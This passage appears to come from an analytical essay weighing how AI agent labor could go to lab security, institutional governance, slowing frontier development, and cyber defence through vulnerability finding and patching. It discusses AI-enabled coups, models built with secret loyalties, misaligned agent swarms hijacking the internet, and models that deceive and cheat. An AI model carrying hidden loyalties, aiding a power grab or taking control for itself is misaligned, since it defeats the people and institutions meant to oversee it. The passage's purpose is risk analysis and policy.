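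An invented example shows when this works. The leader advances one step a month, and its rival copies each model three months later. On its own, the rival would advance only 0.2 steps a month. If the leader stops for a year, the rival catches up after three months and ends the year 1.8 steps ahead, which is less than two months of the leader's normal progress. The leader could avoid falling behind at all by matching the rival's pace once they are level, which the roadmap calls "China match." But if the rival could advance 0.8 steps a month on its own, it would end the year more than seven steps ahead of a leader that stopped.

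The argument also requires the leader's domestic competitors to slow down, since otherwise one of them would take the lead and the rival would copy that company instead. It also depends on an estimate of how fast the rival could move without leaks, and the leaks make that speed hard to observe.

Even where the conditions hold, security still slows rivals down. In the example, a rival that starts three steps behind would need 15 months to catch up if it can't copy anything more, but only three if it can. Good security would also keep the most dangerous models away from people who would remove their safeguards. So the roadmap's case weakens the claim that developers must secure the weights before they can use lead time for safety, but theft would still do harm. A government that could get all its developers to slow down together would have less reason to put laboratory security ahead of alignment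 research. A single company with close competitors could not count on such a slowdown, so it would have more reason to assign agents to its own security now.

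## Governance capacity if structural disruption comes first, 2025 onward

A government can get its developers to slow down together only if it understands what they are doing, can agree on a rule, and can enforce it in time. Three publications from early 2025 describe how institutions could lose these abilities, or fall under the control of a few people, before anyone releases an engineered virus or loses control of a misaligned system. If that happens, structural disruption is the binding risk, and the agents should help institutions.

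### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems have also always needed human work, which the paper suggests may matter even more. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and consumers have money mainly because employers pay them. Labor's share of US GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

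AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply would remove this need, even if nobody planned it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could also ignore its voters.

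Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would let them automate more.

In this account, the outcome could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each system with its owner would not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They suggest measuring the loss of influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and strengthening democratic processes, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces profits, the more reason companies have to evade it, and countries that adopt it alone may lose power to countries that do not.

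The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and some of the comparisons count against it. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This suggests that disempowerment is avoidable, but that preparation has to come first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that disempowerment scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A serious accident or an agreed slowdown would interrupt that progress.

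It is also unclear whether this risk will come first. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed four fifths of that probability on control passing between 2030 and 2040, which is later than many people expect a serious cyberattack or biological attack. However, people may lose the ability to change course years before the worst harm, as in the cases where no visible moment marks the lock-in.

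### Coups that need few helpers

A small group could take power much faster than this. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the oldest obstacle to a coup, which is that the plotters need many other people. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
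- Someone inside a developer could build secret loyalties into a model, which other institutions then adopt without knowing.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6% chance of avoiding any refusal or exposure, while one that needs 10 has a 60% chance. Real refusals are not independent, since people watch what others do, but replacing 90 of the 100 people with AI would still remove most of the protection against the plot.

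Someone plotting a coup would want a perfectly obedient AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outside groups audit the models for secret loyalties, and share capabilities with several independent institutions. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power.

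A coup could also make misalignment more dangerous. The plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power, and they could not easily ask others to check it, because those people might expose them. If the AI were misaligned, it could use the coup to take power for itself.

### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

Someone might accept all this and still put alignment first, reasoning that an aligned superintelligence could fix the institutions later. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For instance, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

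They are concerned about speed because they estimate that once AI does as much research as people do, its research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while total research effort now grows by less than 5%. A century of technological progress might then take less than a decade, but people would not think or negotiate ten times as fast. If the Cuban missile crisis had run at ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

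They give several reasons why preparation for some problems has to start early:

- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human power grab would come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some. A later superintelligence could not restore the old balance if the people who had seized power controlled it.
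- Early rules can last. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major treaty on outer space has stayed nearly unchanged for almost 60 years.
- Some work takes years at any level of AI. Countries have to negotiate treaties, voters have to wait for elections, and leaders need time to learn about the decisions they will face.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no such reason to share.

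The last reason is weaker than the others. Even a willing country would have to convince its rival that it would keep the bargain after winning, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge is very hard. The incentive also weakens once one side believes it is clearly ahead.

The third reason is the strongest because it would hold even if no one attempted a coup. It applies Ord's idea of serial depth to politics. Treaties and elections seem to be clear examples of the groundwork that deserved some early labor in the two-period model.

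### Work that agents could do for institutions

In their Forethought essay on AI tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest using AI for forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification. Agents could also analyze policies, audit powerful organizations and speed up routine government work. There is some experimental evidence for forecasting and negotiation, and much less for the other uses.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems predict the same real events, an AI system from the British startup Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won one of the 2026 cups. A single win among many entrants is partly luck, and the contest's questions are resolved within months. Whether a law will weaken democratic control over ten years is harder to predict, and nobody can score that forecast in time to learn from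 it. The win is therefore better evidence that agents could warn a ministry about next quarter's cyberattacks or export disputes than that they could predict a law's long-term effects.

For negotiation, the best-known experiment is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They trained a model to mediate between people in small groups who disagreed about political questions. It worked in four steps:

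1. Each person wrote down an opinion.
2. The model drafted several group statements, predicted how each person would rank them and chose the one most likely to win broad support.
3. The participants criticized that statement.
4. The model revised it, and the participants judged the result.

Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in total, participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and preferred them about 56% of the time. Groups often moved toward a shared view. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

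A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professional diplomats. Nobody had to give anything up or carry out what the group had agreed. The study is good evidence that AI can find wording that divided groups will accept, an ability that is useful in drafting a treaty. It provides little evidence about rival states that distrust each other and may be hiding their real positions.

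AI negotiators might help countries reach deals without revealing their positions to each other, in a way that human diplomats can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could each give their secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. This proposal depends on both countries being able to verify that the delegates forgot.

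Verification may be the most valuable of these uses, because some agreements fail only for lack of trust. Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking an agreement undetected and lose 15 if others caught it. It does better by cheating if the chance of detection is below 40%. If agents raised that chance from 30% to 50%, for instance by comparing satellite images of data centers with records of electricity use, both sides might keep an agreement that would otherwise collapse. An AI inspector could also examine a sensitive site and report only whether it complied, but the government would have to allow it in.

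Audits of companies and government departments would look for the kind of drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The researchers suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex laws are becoming. AI agents could collect much of this data from contracts, budgets and legislation. Deciding what levels should cause concern is harder, and the researchers list it as an open question.

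The most immediate problem inside government is access to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Even with access, AI agents would speed up only part of the work. If a new rule takes 24 months, and agents cut analysis and drafting from six months to one, the rule still takes 19 months because consultation, voting and hiring still take 18.

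### Buying time

Governance labor can also go toward slowing AI down, and Greenblatt has argued for using huge amounts of AI labor this way. He thinks a large share of the risk comes from AI that is far smarter than people, and that reducing risks is much easier before anyone builds it. He would have developers stop first at systems about as capable as top human experts and make them trustworthy enough to rely on even for work nobody can check. Those systems would then get at least three years before anyone has to build something much more capable.

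AI labor could make such a delay more likely in two ways. Clear demonstrations of dangerous behavior or capabilities would make governments willing to give up more for a slowdown. Better monitoring and verification would make a slowdown less risky, because each country could check whether its rival was also holding back. Greenblatt concedes that he has no "amazing" proposal for making the expert-level systems trustworthy, so the plan could gain time without solving the problem the delay is meant to address.

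Whether this is a good use of labor depends on the odds of success. Suppose misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year of alignment research by all of a developer's safety agents halves that chance to 10%. If the developer moves a fifth of the agents to verification and demonstrations, the risk falls only to 11.5% that year. But if their work secures a second year of full-scale research that would not otherwise have happened, the risk falls to 5.7%. Moving the agents is worthwhile if they have more than about a 26% chance of securing the second year. No company could expect that much influence over governments. If the work needs only 2% of the agents, however, a chance of about 3% is enough.

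In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would later use it for an internationally coordinated halt. Barnett and Scher compare this plan with a US national project to win the AI race, a continuation of today's light regulation, and a standoff in which states sabotage each other's AI projects. They consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three alternatives.

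People who disagree about a halt can still agree on building the ability to slow down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", in a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter had 1,224 signatures at that point and later passed 1,300. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories did not want a pause, only the option of slowing down later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the case for that option and recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology.

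Verification equipment and agreements take years to prepare, so an allocator who thinks a slowdown might be necessary in 2028 has to start preparing them before knowing whether it will be, to have them ready in time. If no slowdown proved necessary, that work would be wasted, but most of the loss would be a small share of one or two years' labor.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

In September 2026 Amodei moved from preparing for a slowdown to calling for one. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

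His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this.
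3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying it seriously.

The first step makes the others easier, because a company is more likely to hold back if someone independent can confirm that its competitors are doing the same. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second part of the essay, he reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also outlined legislation that would add risk assessments, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

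Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can act on their own, deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. This is a reasonable explanation of what the extra time is for, but it depends on alignment research using that time well. The evidence from automated research so far is strong only for failures that someone can measure.

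He still opposes stopping altogether. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect models from theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The second and third steps conflict because China has less reason to join an agreement that would preserve an American lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to "curb" China's AI development. Alberto Romero quotes that reply in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and reports that Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown. Later that month, the two governments did set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller commitment.

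Another obstacle to a slowdown is financial. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so slowing down might reduce the savings even of people who have never used the technology.

The word "pace" also covers very different policies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents inside a developer's own systems. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set an example, and that this leads others to race too. He considers the safety standards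 it is setting badly inadequate.

The AI Futures Project's preferred policy in *How to pace the US frontier* is a limit on risk that independent assessors enforce, for example less than 1% existential risk per month. Such a limit targets the danger directly, but it needs more preparation and assessors who can estimate the risk well, which nobody has yet shown they can do. The risk also accumulates. A constant 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year, or about 30% if three companies each used the full allowance independently.

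### Slow adoption, legitimacy and entrenched power

Institutions may adopt AI too slowly for any of this to help. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Leaders may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already listen to impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

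Governments could do the slow parts now, such as changing procurement rules, training staff and arranging secure access to future models. They could also agree in advance on what will trigger emergency measures, so that politicians do not have to argue about it during the emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest triggering them when AI has automated half the labor of machine-learning researchers. Governments would need a trustworthy way to measure that. Anthropic itself rates the share of AI R&D that Claude leads, and a company that faced restrictions at 50% would have a reason to report a lower figure. Embedded evaluators could check the figure.

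A deeper objection is that AI can't supply legitimacy. People accept a law they dislike partly because they had a say in choosing those who made it. If AI agents analyze the problem, summarize the public's comments, draft the law and check the draft, elected politicians may approve texts they don't understand. Faster government would then cause the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, so letting citizens vote on everything might not fix this.

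The best reply is to separate the tasks. Agents can count chips, find contradictions in a draft or show how a rule would affect different groups, and people can check samples of that work. Elected officials and courts should keep deciding whose interests come first. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring AI-written laws to be understandable to people, and giving citizens AI delegates that argue for their interests. The delegates might keep up with AI-run institutions, but each citizen would have to trust their own delegate, so delegates are a less certain safeguard than laws people can read.

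The objection about entrenchment is the hardest to answer. A system that verifies a treaty by watching data centers could also be used to watch journalists, and a forecasting tool that warns of unrest could help a government suppress it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effects lasted a couple of months. A government could also try to use this persuasive skill to weaken belief in true accusations against it.

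Supporters answer that the tools should go to many institutions at once, including legislatures, courts, auditors and opposition parties. An opposition party with good AI could notice an illegal order or a suspicious contract sooner. Institutions can use a model on its developer's servers without receiving the model weights, so wide access is compatible with laboratory security. However, the developer could then switch off a court's access or read its questions.

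Developers also have a conflict of interest. A company that supplies the agents for a ministry's AI policy is helping to write the rules that govern it, and even honest agents might reflect the company's assumptions. Governments can reduce this dependence by buying from competing suppliers, asking each for a separate analysis, and running openly available models on their own computers for the most sensitive work. Those models may be less capable, but comparing two data-center inspection reports or checking a draft law for loopholes doesn't always require the best model.

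## Cyber hardening if cyberattack comes first, 2025 onward

Cyberattack became the clearest case of AI misuse arriving early partly because it is easy to test. A cyberattack takes place mostly on computers, so evaluators can let a model carry one out from start to finish on a simulated network. For a biological weapon, which needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, they have to estimate how far a model's advice would get someone. Many criminals also already make a living from hacking, so a capable model would have willing users immediately.

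### Simulated attacks from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

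AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the increase. But the newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

AISI also estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say how much better, because both models completed nearly all of its longest tasks.

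These results apply to small, poorly defended networks. The models started with access to the network, nobody was trying to stop them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

OpenAI tested its next model on harder targets. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the company designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

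- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The designation is OpenAI's own judgment. The company could gain from exaggerating, since a reputation for powerful models attracts customers, but it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, which makes exaggeration less likely.

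Evidence about real attacks is thinner. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* cites figures from Google's threat intelligence group showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws more than doubled between January and October 2026, and that the number of exploited flaws followed a similar trend. The rise in disclosures partly reflects defenders' success at finding flaws. The rise in exploited flaws is more worrying, although it doesn't show that attackers used AI.

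### The owner's advantage

Defenders have an advantage in software that they lack in biology. A program's owner has full access to the code and can search it for flaws before release. The owner can then repair each flaw once and copy the fix to every user at almost no cost, while a vaccine factory has to make every dose. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its aim was for capable models to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do.

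The earlier example of a program with ten flaws supports this hope. When attacker and defender could each find 99% of the flaws, an attack succeeded only 9.5% of the time. But that example assumed that the defender immediately repaired every flaw it found, and slow repair can cancel most of the benefit of excellent search tools. If the defender repairs only 90% of the flaws it finds before the attacker arrives, the chance of a successful attack rises to 68%.

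The advantage also disappears when users don't install the fix. They may be worse off than before, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Some weaknesses, such as a reused password or a badly configured server, are outside the program, and the software's owner can't fix those centrally.

### What AI labor has found and fixed

The first large public test of both finding and fixing software flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to work without human help on real open-source programs in which DARPA had planted 70 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

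Google was doing similar work on software already in use. Its Big Sleep agent had found 20 previously unknown flaws by August 2025, mostly in open-source programs. In October 2025 Google reported that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed each one before it was submitted.

AI models found far more flaws in 2026. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries before its release in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Several partners told Anthropic they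 were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes running totals of the results (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures below come from the first update to those totals and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

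| Glasswing's open-source work | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Repairs grew faster than reports, but most reported flaws were still open in November. Far more possible flaws had not been reported to maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94% of those real. That figure includes already known flaws and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, so it overstates the share of useful discoveries.

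VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, thinks the program has achieved much less than Anthropic implies. Its report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger omits most details of a flaw until a waiting period ends, which may explain some of the gap between 217 and 629. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

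In one of its criticisms, VulnCheck seems to misread more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as second records of Anthropic's own findings. An earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), provides better evidence that delay matters, because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

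OpenAI's program, Daybreak, covers fewer projects and puts more of its effort into repair. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, by early November 2026 the program's open-source work had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them. The accepted patches were about 69% of those produced and equaled 24% of the issues. Anthropic's 12% is a share of reported flaws, so the two programs' rates are not strictly comparable. But sending maintainers a tested patch with the report probably saves them a lot of work.

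### From discovery to installation

A flaw remains dangerous until someone has found it, confirmed it, written a patch, released the patch and installed it. In October 2026 OpenAI used agents for the first three steps on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most cloud servers and every Android phone. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the agents confirmed 948 serious flaws and wrote a patch for each, for $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

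The agents found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). But OpenAI's security researchers review every patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers, who must also review it. If one expert needed four hours for each of the 948 flaws with working exploits, the work would take about 3,800 hours, or nearly two years full-time. By the end of the ten-day exercise, 61 of the flaws had already been patched in the main Linux code.

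Linux has many paid developers and may be coping. On November 8 its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true" (quoted by ITPro). Smaller projects have more trouble. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company now promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

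Anthropic's own reviewers are also a bottleneck in checking findings, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company therefore started a free service in October that sends a model's reports directly to projects that volunteer, without human review first.

It is unclear how much checking this leaves to the maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that in a trial of 97 serious findings, professional testers judged 85 ready to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. An engineer at OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, considered Anthropic's raw reports at least as good as those from people. But VulnCheck found that curl, a tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of its 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and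 confirmed six as low severity, with nine still undecided. Testers mostly check whether a flaw is real, while maintainers also know whether anyone could reach it in normal use. A real bug that no attacker can use still takes up their time.

After maintainers finish a repair, it has to reach users. Developers fixed one severe Linux flaw in mid-October 2026, but on October 31 Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the largest Linux suppliers, still listed their versions as vulnerable (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026)). Their customers then had to install the update, which a hospital or power company may want to test first. Anthropic's total of 629 repairs covers only fixes that maintainers have released, so nobody knows how many computers those fixes protect.

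The whole sequence is much faster when one organization controls most of it. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. Glasswing's open-source work had produced 97 patches by the same date. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to businesses repairing their own code without waiting for volunteers.

### Ten times the discovery, twice the capacity

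A hypothetical project shows what happens when only discovery, the first stage, becomes much faster. Its maintainers used to receive 10 reports a month and repair all 10. One in ten flaws was serious, so they fixed one serious flaw a month. AI then makes discovery ten times faster, while new tools and some extra money double the maintainers' repair capacity. They now receive 100 reports a month and can repair 20.

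The backlog grows by 80 flaws a month. After six months it contains 480, which is two years of work even if no more reports arrive. Total repairs have only doubled. Whether the maintainers fix the 10 serious flaws in each month's reports depends on whether they can tell which ones are serious.

| What the maintainers know | Serious flaws repaired each month | Serious flaws left each month |
|---|---|---|
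| Which 10 are serious | 10 | 0 |
| That the serious ones are among 50 reports labeled "serious" | 4 | 6 |
| Nothing about severity | 2 | 8 |

With accurate ratings, the maintainers make ten times as many serious repairs, even though their capacity has only doubled. Without ratings, they make only twice as many. In that case, doubling discovery again would add nothing, because they would still pick 20 reports at random and one in ten would still be serious. Doubling their capacity again would raise the number of serious repairs from two to four.

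Current ratings are closer to the middle row. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way (Garrity). An allocator who already has more findings than people can handle should therefore move agents from searching to checking severity, testing patches and adapting fixes to older versions. Anthropic has announced a similar shift in its support for defenders, from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes deployed.

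The flaws in the backlog already existed, so finding them did not create the danger. But attackers' tools are improving too, and a long list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. So far the damage seems limited. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or many may have been repaired in time.

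### Giving defenders the model first

A protective capability is most valuable when it arrives before the danger it counters. If vulnerabilities are slow to repair, defenders need to start before attackers have equally good tools. Developers have therefore adopted staged access, which gives selected defenders a capable model before the public gets it, or a version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic, for example, expanded access in stages. About 50 organizations had Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and the program then added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Claude Fable 5 brought similar ability to the general public, but with safeguards that block security work attackers could also use. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model.

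That last step depends on the difference between access to a model and access to its output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior happens when users can steer a model. Someone who receives only a list of flaws in their own code, with suggested patches, has much less opportunity to use the model against others. But the product's designers decide in advance what defenders can ask for, and their choices may not suit an unusual system or an emergency.

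OpenAI also has several levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, a specialized model called GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. The version available to verified defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue responded to only 2%, so verification gave defenders little access to the most sensitive abilities. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it first opened the model's advanced security functions to a small group of testers and acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

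### Who is chosen, and how long the head start lasts

The developer decides who counts as a defender, and it has commercial reasons to prefer large customers. It also has good reason to start with big software suppliers, since one repair at a company such as Microsoft can protect millions of people. But a water utility or a small hospital has its own badly configured systems that no supplier will fix. OpenAI now offers $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to local governments, community banks, infrastructure operators and similar groups. The subsidy lowers the price, but many of these organizations have nobody on staff who can judge a proposed fix.

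A wider group also makes leaks more likely, as the reported breach of Mythos Preview through a contractor's access suggests. Each new partner adds people and computers that the developer does not control, so an allocator has to weigh the flaws that partner would fix against the chance that it would let an attacker in.

The head start may be short. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, a result that only Mythos Preview had achieved as of April. Schneier denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws, though AISI's April comparison gives some reason to think it was briefly ahead in the related skill of carrying out simulated attacks. One company's restrictions do little if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

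Open-weight models set a firmer limit because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot withdraw the models once released. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate was for general ability, and the lag in cyber skills may be longer or shorter.

Suppose it takes one month to confirm a flaw, half a month to repair it and two months for most users to install the repair. With a six-month head start, defenders can deal in time with the flaws they find in the first two and a half months. With a three-month head start, they can't deal in time with even the flaws they find on the first day. If automatic updates cut installation to half a month, a three-month head start would be enough for the flaws they find in the first month. Faster installation can therefore help defenders as much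 as a longer delay before the public release.

### Software that nobody maintains

Staged access can't help a system if nobody can repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes an October 2026 report that lists 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Many applications use libxml2 to read data files. Its maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, stepped down in 2025 after years of work for little income. Old factory controllers and medical devices can be even harder to fix if the manufacturer has closed or stopped issuing updates.

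Free scanning may miss the projects in the most trouble. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The rule is sensible because more reports would only add to an overloaded volunteer's backlog, but it excludes projects that can't keep up. Agents could write patches for these projects, but someone with authority over each project still has to accept and release them. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, calls working with existing projects the "tricky" step, because open source has always depended on trust between people (Higgins, in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*).

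Money can buy some of the missing human time. The Atlantic Council notes that seven technology companies and AI developers gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers sort and repair the large volume of reported flaws. Anthropic's later fund for open-source security is larger, at $35 million, but consists of credits for using Claude. The credits help projects that lack tools, but they don't pay volunteers who are short of time.

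If a system has no maintainer, its users have to protect themselves. Agents can help them find every place they depend on an abandoned component, replace it with a maintained one and test that everything still works. If a machine can't be updated or replaced, its owner can disconnect it from the internet, limit who can log in and keep records that reveal an intrusion. Anthropic recommends basic controls like these because they improve security even when a patch never arrives.

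## What 2026 showed about which risk comes first

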